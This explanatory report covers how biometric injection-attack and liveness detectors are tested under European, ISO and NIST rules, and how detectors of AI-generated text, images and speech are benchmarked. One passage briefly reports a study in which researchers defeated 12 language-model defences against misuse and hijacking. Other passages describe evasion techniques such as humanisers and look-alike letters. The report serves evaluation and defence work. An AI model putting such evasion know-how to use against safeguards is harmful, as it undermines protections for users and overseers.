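The French standards body AFNOR proposed an international standard in October 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Ballot text for NP 25456* (2024). A joint group of information security and biometrics experts started from CEN's text and circulated a first draft in April 2025. ISO/IEC list the project at stage 20.60, a working draft whose comment period has closed. The Serbian standards institute's copy of the listing dates that stage to 6 June 2025. Publication is planned for 2027, so the details below may change.

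An evaluation begins with a "security target", a document that describes the product, the threats it faces and its defences. The developer may write it, but the evaluator has to check that it covers all existing threats. The evaluator must also use some methods and some content that the document doesn't list, so a developer can't limit the test to attacks the product is known to stop.

The evaluator then tries to inject simple content. If no injection method works in the time available, the evaluator does not need to prepare anything more elaborate. This saves effort, but it means a product can pass without anyone testing its deepfake detector. If an attacker later finds a way to inject content, that untested detector will be the only remaining defence.

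If an injection method works, the evaluator uses it to inject different kinds of content and records which attacks succeed. If an attack succeeds once, it identifies a weakness, and a second success shows that an attacker can exploit it. The evaluator scores each repeatable attack by the effort it takes, using a points system like those for presentation attacks, and compares the score with the level of the test.

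| | Substantial (Level 2) | High (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Total working time, including the report | 25 person-days | At least 30 person-days |
| Species of injected content | At least 10 | At least 15 |
| Injection methods | At least 2 | At least 3 |
| A repeatable attack fails the product if it scores | 39 points or less | Any total, unless a factor is rated "not practical" |

The lowest level, Basic, involves no attacks. Developers can assess their own products, or a laboratory can check them in two or three days.

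The minimum requirements leave gaps even at the High level. Fifteen species and three methods make 45 possible combinations, but an evaluator could meet both minimums with 15 of them, one for each species. The 30-day minimum allows two days per species, less than the two and a half days at the Substantial level. Laboratories can spend longer and reuse content from earlier evaluations, but such a test is still unlikely to produce an attack that takes months to develop.

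To pass, a product must also avoid rejecting too many genuine users. The laboratory runs at least 300 genuine transactions and compares the share that the product wrongly rejects with the figure in the security target. The draft recommends a maximum of 15%. Under the Rule of 30, measuring an error rate requires at least 30 errors, so 300 transactions are enough if the true rate is 10%, but not if it is 1%, which would produce only about three errors.

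Under the rule for attacks, a product can pass even if the laboratory finds a repeatable attack on it. Suppose a laboratory tests two products at the Substantial level and finds one repeatable attack on each. The attack on the first product scores 38 points, so that product fails. The attack on the second scores 41, so that product passes, and the laboratory records the attack as a "residual risk".

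As with presentation attacks, the score can fall later if the attack becomes easier. The draft gives 10 points to an attack that takes more than 25 working days to find and 6 points to one that takes between 7 and 25. If new software shortens the search for the second attack from six weeks to three, its score drops from 41 to 37, and the product would fail the test it had passed.

### Two ways of thinking about a test

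ISO/IEC 30107-3 requires an error rate for each species of attack, but the draft injection standard calls for error rates only on genuine users. For attacks, the evaluator reports which ones they could repeat and how hard they were to carry out. Andrew Hughes, a member of the ISO committee who works for the liveness company FaceTec, told Biometric Update that biometrics experts think in terms of large-scale statistics, while information security experts ask "did I get in or not?"

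The second question suits attacks that work every time better than those that work only occasionally. Suppose one injected deepfake in 100 gets past the detector. An evaluator who injects 20 has about a 2% chance of seeing the two successes that count as a repeatable attack. A criminal who automates the attack and makes 1,000 attempts on different accounts can expect about ten successes. Since injection is easy to repeat, it would make sense to also require an error rate for the content detector, reported with the number of trials.

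### Who requires injection testing

Europe has the most specific rules. *Policy and security requirements for trust service components providing identity proofing* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, covers companies that check people's identities for services such as electronic signatures. For "Baseline" identity proofing, an accredited laboratory must test the injection defences at CEN's Substantial level by the end of 2026. "Extended" identity proofing requires a test at CEN's High level. Liveness detection needs a separate laboratory evaluation by the same date, and companies must repeat both evaluations at least every two years.

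The EU regulation on electronic identification and trust services, known as eIDAS, governs the providers of officially recognised ("qualified") certificates. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) makes ETSI's document the reference standard for checking the identity of people who receive these certificates, but it applies only from 19 August 2027. The end-of-2026 deadline is therefore ETSI's, and it will pass before the regulation applies. Trade press coverage, such as *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026), presents it as a deadline for the providers.

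In a joint paper, ANSSI and BSI, the French and German cybersecurity agencies, also call for both liveness and injection detection in any system that uses video to enrol people in the EU's digital identity wallets. Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* reports that remote enrolment will require High-level injection certification, although the article relies partly on a vendor's blog.

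The US rules are less specific about testing. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63A-4, July 2025) allow fewer than 7% of impostor presentation attacks to succeed in a test that follows ISO/IEC 30107-3. For injection, providers must use technical controls to increase confidence that a real sensor produced the video, and they must analyse the video for signs of forgery. They must also test their image analysis on available fakes, record the miss rate for each kind and share the results with client organisations on request. But the guidelines set no maximum miss rate for these fakes and name no standard for the test, so one provider could comply with a miss rate of 2% and another with 40%, measured on different fakes.

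Laboratories have responded to the European demand. In June 2026, iBeta launched an injection detection testing service covering up to Level 3, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article. David Yambay, iBeta's assistant director, says the approaching European deadline is forcing many vendors to consider a test. Mayhew's *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge* (2026) reports that more laboratories were qualified to offer such assessments by September.

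iBeta gives a product credit for stopping an injection by any means, even if its dedicated injection detector played no part. This is sensible for a bank, which cares only about whether the thief gets in. But a company that reuses the detector in another app can't assume that it will get the same result, because the new app may lack the other defences.

### A result applies to one route

A low error rate against one type of attack can be a poor measure of the whole system's security. Suppose a bank's liveness check lets through 1% of presentation attacks, while half of all injection attacks succeed. If 20% of attackers inject a video and the rest hold fakes up to the camera, 10.8% of all attacks succeed, almost 11 times the rate in the laboratory's liveness report. If all attackers switch to injection, the rate rises to 50%, even though the liveness check's error rate for presentation attacks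 is still 1%.

The check is still worth having. If 60% of presentation attacks would succeed without it, the bank has reduced the overall success rate from at least 50% to 10.8%. It has stopped the thieves who can only hold up a tablet, and the others now need more skill. But it would be a mistake to treat the 1% as the success rate for all attacks on the login process.

Even Namirial, an identity verification provider, mixes up the scopes of the two standards. It lists its injection detection under ISO/IEC 30107-3 and its presentation attack detection under CEN/TS 18099. These should be swapped. Biometric Update's *Namirial obtains ETSI certification for remote identity proofing* repeats the error. It is probably a slip, but a customer who relied on the listing would be wrong about what each test covered.

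Standards also take years to cover a new attack route. Germany's BSI and the EAB were examining injection attacks in 2021. CEN's specification followed about three years later, and the international standard is planned for 2027, about six years after that early work. Yambay calls the CEN specification a stopgap and says that ISO standards take longer because they need more cooperation and debate. ISO/IEC also has a proposal for a separate standard on testing deepfake detection in biometric systems, *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection — Testing and reporting*.

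ETSI partly makes up for this delay by requiring companies to keep their injection defences up to date between laboratory tests. This requirement can cover newly discovered attacks, but it depends on each company's knowledge of current threats, and an independent laboratory may not check the updated defences for up to two years.

There are still good reasons to keep each test narrow. If a laboratory had to try "any attack", its result would depend heavily on which attacks its staff happened to think of, and another laboratory could not repeat the work. With a defined route, both laboratories know what to build, and buyers can compare products. The routes also require different skills, since someone who casts excellent silicone masks may know nothing about phone software. Separate results also help a developer see which defence to fix.

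This argument supports narrow tests as long as someone decides which combination of tests a customer needs. For complete systems, the draft's editors strongly recommend a presentation attack test alongside the injection test, and ETSI requires both. The two tests can still leave gaps. For example, a bank whose supplier has passed both still needs someone to examine the cryptography that protects the video between the phone and the server.

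## What test reports and certificates must disclose

A bank has to understand its supplier's existing test results before it can decide which further tests the supplier needs. But the laboratory sends its full report to the supplier, which paid for the test, and the bank may see only a short letter or a certificate.

### What a full report must contain

The table lists the main reporting rules in ISO/IEC 30107-3, taken from the text at Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh. "No" in the last column means the rule is not on the standard's conformance list.

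| What the report must state | Mistake that readers could make without it | Needed for conformance? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of attacker and types of attack | Taking a test of impostors as evidence about a watchlist | Yes |
| The product tested, with all its settings | Assuming that customers get the same settings | No |
| What the evaluator knew about the detector | Giving a blind attempt as much weight as one guided by design documents | No |
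| Number of species, materials and fakes | Mistaking 150 presentations of one mask for a test of 150 masks | Yes |
| How the laboratory made the fakes, and with what effort | Mistaking crude masks for good ones | No |
| Who did what in the test, and their experience | Mistaking a beginner's failure for a strong detector | Yes |
| Right and wrong decisions for each species | Overlooking a weak species because the average is good | Yes |
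| Non-response rates and their sample sizes | Crediting the detector when the sensor never reacted | Yes |

Surprisingly, the second row is optional. A laboratory could claim conformance without listing the product's settings, although it must explain how it used the detector's scores and decisions to classify presentations.

The rule on who did what covers four roles. The test subject makes the genuine presentations. The creator designs and makes the fakes, the source is the person whose face or fingerprint the fakes copy, and the presenter shows them to the sensor. If one person has several roles, the report must disclose this.

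Roles matter most when the test includes matching. If a presenter wears a thin copy of a customer's fingerprint, the sensor may read the presenter's own print through it. If the presenter is enrolled in the system, it may then match the presenter's own record, which isn't evidence about the fake. The standard therefore bars enrolled presenters from making such attacks in impostor tests. In concealer tests, presenters must be enrolled, because otherwise a failed match wouldn't show that the disguise had worked.

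Laboratories must also break down their results by source. If a laboratory makes masks of 15 people, presents each mask ten times and sees ten successes, the error rate is 6.7% whether ten masks succeeded once each or one mask succeeded every time. In the second case, the laboratory has found a golden fake, or perhaps a person whose face is unusually easy to copy.

The standard includes a warning that a detector's reported performance "does not provide any information regarding its effectiveness" against untested attacks. Laboratories do not have to repeat this warning in their reports or public summaries.

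### What the public sees

When laboratories write public summaries, the standard lets them redact or generalise sensitive details, such as how to make a fake or a weakness in a particular product. iBeta publishes its summaries as letters. Its *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters* says it posts them free of charge, but only with the vendor's written consent.

In a letter dated 30 December 2025, Borgstrom (2025), iBeta's director of biometrics, reports a Level 2 test of a face liveness check from the company Iris ID. Testers presented each of five species of fake 150 times and made one genuine presentation for every three attacks. None of the 750 attacks produced the result "Live".

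The FIDO Alliance issues certificates instead. The table compares Borgstrom's letter with a certificate that the FIDO Alliance (2024) issued to iProov for a face verification product.

| Item | Iris ID letter | iProov certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Device, algorithm version, demo application and operating system | Product name only |
| Threshold and other settings | Missing | Missing |
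| Type of attacker | Missing | Impostor, from the name of the error rate |
| What the evaluators knew | Missing | Missing |
| Species | Five, not named | Missing |
| Fakes | Made with "mid-level methods"; number missing | Missing |
| Roles and experience | Only that the subjects were cooperative | Missing |
| Successful attacks | 0% of 750 | 0.00%; number of attacks missing |
| Genuine users rejected | Left to the final report | 0.14% |
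| Non-responses | Missing | Missing |

Neither document violates the standard, because neither is the full report. But a buyer who has only the letter can't tell whether the five species were quite different attacks or variations on a paper mask.

The letter's most serious omission is the bona fide error rate, since a detector that rejects everyone also stops every attack. iBeta's limit for this test was 15%, so the product could have rejected up to 37 of the 250 genuine presentations (50 per species) and still passed. iBeta at first set no limit on these errors, then set one of 20% and later lowered it to 15%, or 10% for Level 3.

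An October letter (Borgstrom, 2025) reports that Identy.io's software stopped all 1,500 attacks, 750 on each of two phones, but again leaves the bona fide error rate to the final report. The exact figure matters because Identy.io's rate of about 6% in the Homeland Security rally was over the department's limit but would have been well within iBeta's. The rate in iBeta's test may have been quite different, because iBeta tested passive liveness and the rally system was active.

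iProov's certificate gives the share of genuine users rejected, but only one figure for attacks. Under the FIDO Alliance's 2025 rules, a laboratory makes 150 attacks with each of 14 species, or 2,100 in total. Suppose ten attacks succeed, all from the same species. The success rate is 6.7% for that species and 0.5% overall. iProov's 0.00% means the same on either reading, but a certificate with a rate of 0.5% would need to state which rate it was. The full report must include the rate for the most successful species.

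### Conformance, accreditation and certification

Conformance to ISO/IEC 30107-3 means that a laboratory planned, ran and reported a test according to the standard, not that the product did well. The standard covers test methods, reporting and a classification of attacks (ISO/IEC, 2023). It sets no maximum error rate, so a report showing that 60% of masks got through could conform fully.

iBeta itself explains that a conforming test is not a certification of the product. It used the word "certification" until an accreditation audit in March 2019 corrected this. Its letters still blur the distinction, because Borgstrom writes that the products were tested to the ISO standard and found "in compliance with Level 2", which is iBeta's own level.

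NIST accredits iBeta through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), whose auditors approve the laboratory's procedures and report templates. Accreditation gives buyers a reason to trust the laboratory's methods, but it does not mean that NIST has approved a particular result. Gail Audette of iBeta told Biometric Update that audits move to a two-year schedule after the first approval. She also recalled that NIST's press office once contacted a vendor to correct a claim on the vendor's website.

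In FIDO's and Android's programmes, a laboratory tests the product and someone else decides whether to certify it. *Information About Evaluations* (Bhattacharjee, 2025) describes this process at the Swiss Biometrics Center, a laboratory accredited by both. The laboratory follows the certification body's procedure, which the vendor cannot influence, and writes a report. The vendor then applies to FIDO or Android for the certificate.

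The same laboratory also sells independent evaluations. It agrees on the protocol with the vendor in advance and can provide a letter to "certify" the result. The laboratory's letters can therefore cover tests over which vendors had very different amounts of control.

BixeLab tested Aware's product and FIDO issued the certificate, although the headline of Biometric Update's *BixeLab joins FIDO Face Verification program, certifies Aware* credits BixeLab with the certification. The government tests run by NIST and DHS don't certify products either, as FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometric Certification FAQ* notes. The FAQ also questions whether customers will trust a custom test by a single laboratory. The concern is fair, but FIDO has an interest in raising it because it sells the alternative, a certification that FIDO Alliance's *Biometric Component Certification* lists at $12,000 for members and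 $15,600 for others.

### How vendors can show only their best results

Vendors have several opportunities to present their products selectively. Some of these practices are documented, while others are only possible.

FIDO confirms that vendors choose and hire an accredited laboratory themselves. A vendor could pick the laboratory with the least inventive testers, but the sources here document no case of this. FIDO tries to limit differences between laboratories by training and auditing them and checking that the fakes they use in tests are roughly equivalent.

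iBeta allows retests after a failure, according to its staff. Borgstrom does not mention in either letter whether the product passed on the first attempt. According to iBeta's *Biometrics Capability Statement* (2020), clients may receive discrepancy reports, which could help a vendor find the cause of a failure. This is useful if the vendor fixes the underlying weakness, but a vendor could instead fix only the failure on the particular fakes used in the test. It is unknown whether any vendor has done so.

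Biometric Update's *iBeta expands biometric PAD compliance letter listing to help buyers* reports that some iBeta clients chose not to disclose that they had taken part in testing. iBeta confirms that its list of products that passed is therefore incomplete. The list also omits failures, so readers can't calculate a pass rate from it.

This makes lucky passes hard to recognise. In the earlier example, a detector that missed 2% of one type of attack had about a 20% chance of meeting a 1% limit in 150 attempts. If 20 vendors submitted equally weak detectors, about four would pass on that type. The public would see up to four letters reporting a pass and none of the 16 or so failures.

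FIDO keeps failures private too. Under the FIDO Alliance's certification policy (2024), only its secretariat and the laboratory know about a pending application. Some certificates are confidential, and a suspended product disappears from the public list without an announcement. But the secretariat can tell FIDO's working groups the total numbers of requests and certificates. FIDO could publish these totals to give buyers some idea of the pass rate without naming a vendor.

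**Changing the product after a pass.** iBeta states that a result is valid only for the version it tested. Its list shows that Shufti Pro passed Level 1 in October 2024 with version 1.3.9 of its Android software, Level 2 in April 2025 with version 1.5.4 and Level 3 a year later with version 1.9.8. The company can truthfully say that it passed all three levels, but the list doesn't show that any single version did. Iris ID's algorithm also changed between levels. iBeta (2025) tested version 2.4.2 at Level 1 in July, five months before the Level 2 letter for version 2.5.3.

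A new version may well be better than the old one, but nobody outside the company can tell. A change that reduces false flags may also let more attacks through. Some vendors do submit the same version twice, as RealSense did for Levels 1 and 2 in early 2026.

The tested version may also differ from the one on sale. ID Tech Wire's *PART FOUR*, a guide to iBeta's test that quotes the head of the liveness company FaceTec, recommends submitting a modified app that allows thousands of attempts and has its protection against reverse engineering removed. Some of these changes are reasonable, since testers would struggle to make 150 attacks on an app that locked after five. But readers need to know about any changes made for the test.

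**Revealing an alias.** DHS gave the systems in its rally code names and let vendors decide whether to identify themselves. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* names the companies behind five of the 18 systems. Three of those five systems missed at least one goal, but each company had something to advertise.

Aware, which entered two of the five systems, said that its active system stopped all attacks in classes A and B and its passive system stopped all those in class C. The passive system still did not meet the overall limit for attacks. Aware also revealed the systems' code names, A1 and P2, so readers can look for their other results instead of relying on the company's summary, which buyers cannot do for the vendors that stayed anonymous.

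### What FIDO does about later changes

A FIDO face verification certificate has an expiry date, unlike iBeta's letters. FIDO's 2024 policy sets a three-year term, followed by a six-month grace period. iProov's certificate runs for three and a half years, so it seems to include the grace period.

If someone finds a vulnerability in the software during that time, or the vendor makes a significant update, the vendor must send FIDO an impact analysis, and FIDO decides whether the product needs another test. This is better than leaving buyers to compare version numbers, but it depends on the vendor to recognise and report significant changes. The policy also requires certificates to state the product's version, which would help buyers check for changes themselves. iProov's certificate, issued under an earlier version of the policy, doesn't include the product's version.

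The rules for login devices let a laboratory retest a product on the data it collected last time after a major software change that affects matching, but only if it hasn't given those data to the vendor. A vendor that had the data could have adjusted the new software to do well on them.

These rules may since have changed for face verification, which has a separate policy listed in FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation*. The alliance's *Resource Documentation* lists the 2024 version as active for components of login devices.

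The Swiss Biometrics Center's *Attestation Letters* keeps two 2022 letters for an app by the company Mobai on the public list but marks them as superseded by a 2025 evaluation, so buyers can see both the history and the current result.

### Secret recipes and public checking

A laboratory has good reasons not to publish exactly how it made its fakes. Publication makes an attack easier to copy, and vendors could prepare for the published methods instead of improving their detectors more generally.

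But secrecy makes the results harder to check. If a laboratory reports only that a product stopped 150 masks, outsiders can't tell whether the product is strong or the testers were bad at making masks, and another laboratory can't repeat the test.

FIDO compromises by sharing the recipes with a few parties. Laboratories must send them to FIDO's secretariat, which compares the fakes used by different laboratories, and to the vendor "well in advance of testing". Only the vendor may pass the finished report to anyone besides FIDO. The vendor, which has the strongest reason to prepare for the test, therefore knows the recipes, but the customers who rely on the result do not.

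In 2021, FIDO prescribed 10 of the 12 fakes for its test, according to Biometric Update. Audette warned at the time that vendors would design systems to beat the listed attacks and that attackers would then use others. FIDO's 2025 rules require four of the 14 types of fake to be tailored to the product's technology. This makes the test less predictable from one product to the next, but the rule about sending recipes to the vendor makes no exception for these four. NIST did not tell developers which attacks it had chosen.

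FIDO also requires laboratories to log every interaction with the product, including preparatory attempts and changes to the threshold. Each entry gives the time, the tester, the type of attempt, and the expected and actual outcomes. The log stays at the laboratory, but FIDO can ask to see it. An independent reviewer with similar access could find a discarded bad result or an unexplained change of settings without making instructions for the attacks public.

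A laboratory could publish much of what is missing from public letters, including the bona fide error rate, the non-response rates, the number of fakes and the testers' experience, without helping anyone build a mask. The error rate for each species of fake is more sensitive, because it could show attackers which fake to use. Labels such as "species A" would conceal the type of fake while still letting buyers see whether the detector has a weak point.

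## How detectors of AI-generated content are tested today

A bank buying a liveness check can ask for a test report that follows ISO/IEC 30107-3, but a school buying a detector of AI-written essays usually has to rely on the vendor's figures and academic benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks are fixed tests, although machine learning researchers had shown by 2017 that performance on a fixed test is a poor guide to performance against an attacker who adapts.

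### What machine learning learned about adaptive attacks

Tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to a person, can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors of such pictures, built by several groups, against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know that the detector existed, the second knew its method but not its exact parameters, and the third knew both.

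Six of the ten detectors did much worse than people had believed, even against an attacker unaware of them, because Carlini and Wagner used a strong attack. Against an attacker who knew everything about them, five detectors added no protection, three added very little, and the remaining two helped only on simple images.

Two detectors caught at least 98% of handwritten digits altered to fool a classifier when the attacker did not know about the detectors. Carlini and Wagner then designed the attack to fool the detectors as well, and it succeeded every time with changes only about 10% larger.

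A tester can easily stop too soon and conclude that a detector is fairly robust. Another detector runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags a picture if the answers disagree. It caught 60% of the attacks in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to get past it. They worked out why, changed what the attack was optimising, and then got past the detector 98% of the time.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. It also recommends scoring each image by the attack that does best on it. Suppose one attack fools a detector on half the images and another fools it on the other half. The detector's error rate is 50% against each attack, so the maximum over attack species is also 50%, but an attacker who can try both gets every image through.

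By 2020 researchers were following the advice to test adaptively for nearly all new defences against adversarial examples, up from almost none in 2017. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences. The developers had often reused attacks that beat an earlier defence without adjusting them to the new one. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated. Calling a test "adaptive" in a report therefore tells readers little unless the testers also describe what they tried.

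The same has since happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 defences against misuse and hijacking, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

These studies show what skilled people can do with time, computing power and, in many cases, full knowledge of the defence. A student with an essay due the next day has none of these, so the results are a poor guide to how often an essay detector fails in a classroom. However, the student can buy a tool from someone who has these resources.

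### The RAID benchmark for text

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built *RAID*, a text benchmark that several later studies reuse. They collected about 15,000 human texts of eight kinds, including news, recipes and poems, and had 11 language models write counterparts from the titles. They then altered the texts in 11 ways, for example by paraphrasing them, swapping in synonyms or replacing letters with look-alikes. With all the variants, RAID has more than six million texts.

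Each detector's threshold was set so that it flagged 5% of the human texts. At that setting, a teacher who checks 200 essays that students wrote themselves can expect ten false flags. ZeroGPT, one of the 12 detectors, flagged at least 16.9% of the human texts at every threshold.

Many developers claim at least 99% accuracy. At the 5% setting, the best detector, Originality, caught 85% of the unaltered AI texts, and GPTZero caught 66.5%. The developers' claims could still be true, because GPTZero caught 99% of the texts from ChatGPT and 97% of those from GPT-4. Its average was low because it missed most texts from some less popular models, including 75% of those from the basic version of the open model MPT. A buyer would need to know which models produced the texts that a vendor used to calculate its 99%.

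Dugan and colleagues give separate results for six of the alterations. The table converts them to attack error rates (the share of AI texts that each detector missed) and adds an average.

| Detector | Unaltered AI texts | Average of six alterations | Worst of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 15% | 27% | 91% (look-alike letters) |
| Binoculars | 20% | 36% | 62% (look-alike letters) |
| RADAR | 29% | 34% | 41% (look-alike letters) |
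| GPTZero | 34% | 36% | 39% (synonyms or missing articles) |

Originality has the lowest average error rate but by far the highest maximum. GPTZero looks mediocre on unaltered text, but none of the six alterations raised its error rate above 39%, so someone who had read the results and wanted to cheat would much rather face Originality. At least in their 2024 versions, the two products are real counterparts of ISO's two invented systems.

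Even these maxima are too low for some texts, because each one pools the output of 11 language models. Binoculars, which relies on how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, caught every news story GPT-4 generated under one setting but only 0.1% of those Mistral generated under another, though nobody had tried to disguise the Mistral stories. The model and its settings are part of how an attack is made, so RAID contains hundreds of species.

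In RAID, a fixed test, Dugan and colleagues assume an attacker who has one attempt and knows nothing about the detector, which is roughly the lowest level of attack potential. They point out that a real attacker could query a detector repeatedly. To discourage developers from training for the test, they keep the answers for 10% of the data secret and list detectors trained on RAID separately, but they still expect developers to specialise in whatever the benchmark covers.

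### Altering the human texts too

*MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for testing text detectors, alters only the AI texts, as is common practice. Testers who do this can't find out how the same alterations affect a detector's results on human-written texts, even though honest writers also use grammar checkers and translation software.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, altered both the human and the AI texts. They ran nine openly available detectors on samples from RAID and a second collection, DetectRL. For each alteration they calculated the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. The AUROC is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

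One simple detector, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to its words, had an AUROC of 0.75 on unaltered RAID texts. The AUROC rose to 0.996 when Shill and Nandi added invisible characters to the AI texts alone, but fell to 0.58 when they added them to the human texts as well, because the detector had been reacting to the characters. The alteration appeared to help the detector in 22 of the 99 combinations of detector and alteration on RAID, but the improvement disappeared in all 22 once the human texts had the same treatment.

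With the threshold set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts, the same detector flagged 98% of human texts containing invisible characters, and Binoculars flagged 62%. These figures don't measure how often detectors wrongly flag essays in ordinary classrooms, since honest writers are unlikely to fill their essays with invisible characters. Simple clean-up software restored 97% of the texts exactly and brought the first detector's false flags back down to 1%.

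DetectRL reports that RADAR, a detector trained to withstand paraphrasing, flagged 37% of human texts as AI-generated after software had translated them into another language and back. People who write in their first language and translate the result by machine may well leave similar traces in their text, and cleaning up the text does not remove them.

Replacing words with synonyms hardly raised false flags, but it cut the share of AI texts that Binoculars caught from 74% to 30%. Shill and Nandi found no way to reverse the change.

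The paraphrasing results show why a fixed bona fide error rate is more useful than a summary score. Paraphrasing raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94, but at a 1% bona fide error rate, the share of AI texts it caught fell from 74% to 68%. The AUROC covers every threshold, including those at which a school would accuse a third of its honest students. The detector had improved at thresholds with too many false accusations for anyone to use.

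### Humanised text

A student who wants to avoid detection today would probably use a humaniser, a program that rewrites AI text to read as if a person wrote it. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) introduces Humanize-16K, a benchmark for testing detectors on humanised text. It contains 8,000 human texts, 4,000 AI texts and 4,000 humanised versions, covering student essays, stories, news and introductions to scientific papers. Five editors reworked 250 of the AI texts by hand, three commercial tools processed 765, and language models rewrote the rest.

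Bao and colleagues also report their costs, which is rare. The hand editing cost about $2,000, or $8 a text, and the tools cost about $500, or 65 cents a text. The cheaper tools were also more effective against an existing detector, Fast-DetectGPT, which still detected the hand-edited texts with high accuracy but often failed on the tools' output.

An evaluator who measured an attack's strength by its price would therefore have ranked the two attacks the wrong way round. The points schemes for liveness handle this case better, because they would score making a humaniser, which takes plenty of skill, separately from using one, which takes almost none. The comparison is a little unfair to the editors, though. They were asked to change more than half of each text while keeping its meaning, and they might have done better if they could have checked each draft against a detector.

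The new detector, Triospect, is meant to assess more than a text's wording. It uses a language model to write one version that keeps the ideas in plainer words and another that keeps the style but changes the topic. An existing detector scores both versions and the original, and a statistical model combines the three scores. The rationale is that humanisers mostly change wording, so a text's ideas should still reveal that an AI wrote it.

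When set to flag 1% of human texts, Fast-DetectGPT caught 81% of AI texts before humanising and 31% afterwards. Adding Triospect raised these figures to 84% and 44%, so more than half of the humanised texts still went undetected. Raidar, an older detector, had a higher AUROC on humanised texts (0.91 compared with 0.85) but caught slightly fewer of them at the 1% setting.

The humanised texts are the same for every detector, so the test doesn't show how Triospect would do against a humaniser designed to beat it. The code is public, and a company that sells humanisers has a reason to build one.

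Current commercial detectors can perform even worse. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 642 academic paper abstracts in three ways, then scored the rewrites with Pangram and GPTZero. Pangram missed 14% to 19% of the rewrites, depending on the age of the papers, and GPTZero missed 38% to 44%. After one commercial humaniser processed the rewrites, the two detectors each missed at least 96%.

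That result covers a single humaniser, and Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanised abstracts still meant the same thing. The check matters because a teacher will reject a humanised essay whose argument has become nonsense, even if it gets past the detector. A liveness laboratory checks whether a mask still matches the victim's record for the same reason.

### NIST's contests between generators and detectors

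In NIST's GenAI programme, both attackers and detectors compete. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial in which "generator" teams built AI systems to summarise sets of articles and "discriminator" teams tried to tell these summaries from human ones. NIST (2025) counted 48 valid entries from six generator teams and 348 from 11 discriminator teams.

Some generators fooled most of the detectors, and some detectors caught almost every generator. Iyer and colleagues publish a grid of the AUROC for each pair of entries, which shows the generator each detector was worst at catching. However, each generator entry in the first round had only ten summaries, one per topic. Even if a detector caught all ten, its true miss rate against that generator could be as high as 26%.

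The pilot had two rounds for generators and three for discriminators, so teams on both sides could change their systems between rounds. The pilot was therefore more adaptive than RAID, but much less adaptive than a laboratory test in which the tester adjusts a mask after every failure. Discriminators improved over the three rounds, but some of that may be due to teams dropping out. Only three of the six generator teams entered the second round, and the discriminator teams that stayed may have been the stronger ones.

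For the 2026 text challenge, NIST (2026) has added a third role, "prompters", who write instructions that make the generators produce either accurate text or misleading but believable text. Discriminators must also predict how many readers would believe the text. NIST runs the entries on its own servers with test data that the teams never see. Its programme page listed the launch for October 2026, along with a challenge on image watermarks. NIST also plans contests for images and audio.

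NIST's scoring rules differ from those a security tester would choose. A generator scores best when it brings a discriminator's AUROC close to 0.5, where the discriminator does no better than chance. If the AUROC falls towards 0, meaning that the discriminator rates AI text as more human than human text, NIST counts this as over-deception and a lesser success. That makes sense for a study of whether AI can write like people, but an AUROC of 0 would suit a student who wants to pass off AI text as their own.

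The plan's other main detection measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between a detector's stated probability and the truth. It rewards a detector for giving less extreme probabilities when the evidence is weak, which is useful if a teacher will read those probabilities. Neither the Brier score nor AUROC fixes the share of human texts that a detector flags, so two detectors with the same AUROC could differ greatly in how many AI texts they catch at a 1% false flag rate.

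### Images, video and speech

Image and video benchmarks long consisted of fakes that researchers made themselves. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) instead uses fakes that circulated online in 2024, including 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. Leading open detectors had an AUROC 45% to 50% lower on it than on earlier academic benchmarks, depending on the medium. Commercial detectors did better but were less accurate than human forensic analysts.

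The people who made these fakes had real reasons to deceive someone, which no laboratory can fully imitate. But a collection like this contains only fakes that somebody noticed or suspected, so the most convincing ones may be missing. Nobody knows how much effort went into each fake, or whether its maker tested it against a detector first.

A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI company adds to its images so that software can recognise them later. Tests of watermarks have been more adversarial than most tests of detectors. In a 2024 competition called Erasing the Invisible, contestants tried to remove watermarks from images, and in one of the two tracks they knew which watermarking method had been used. The winning team removed about 96% of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images.

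Among tests of AI-content detectors, those for speech most resemble liveness testing. The ASVspoof challenges began in 2015 to test defences for speaker verification, which recognises people by their voices. The first challenge used ten methods of producing fake speech and withheld five of them from the training data. The best system had an average equal error rate of 1.2% across the ten, but 8.5% on one of the withheld methods. The organisers reported results for each method separately, which made this difference visible. They did so two years before the liveness testing standard first appeared.

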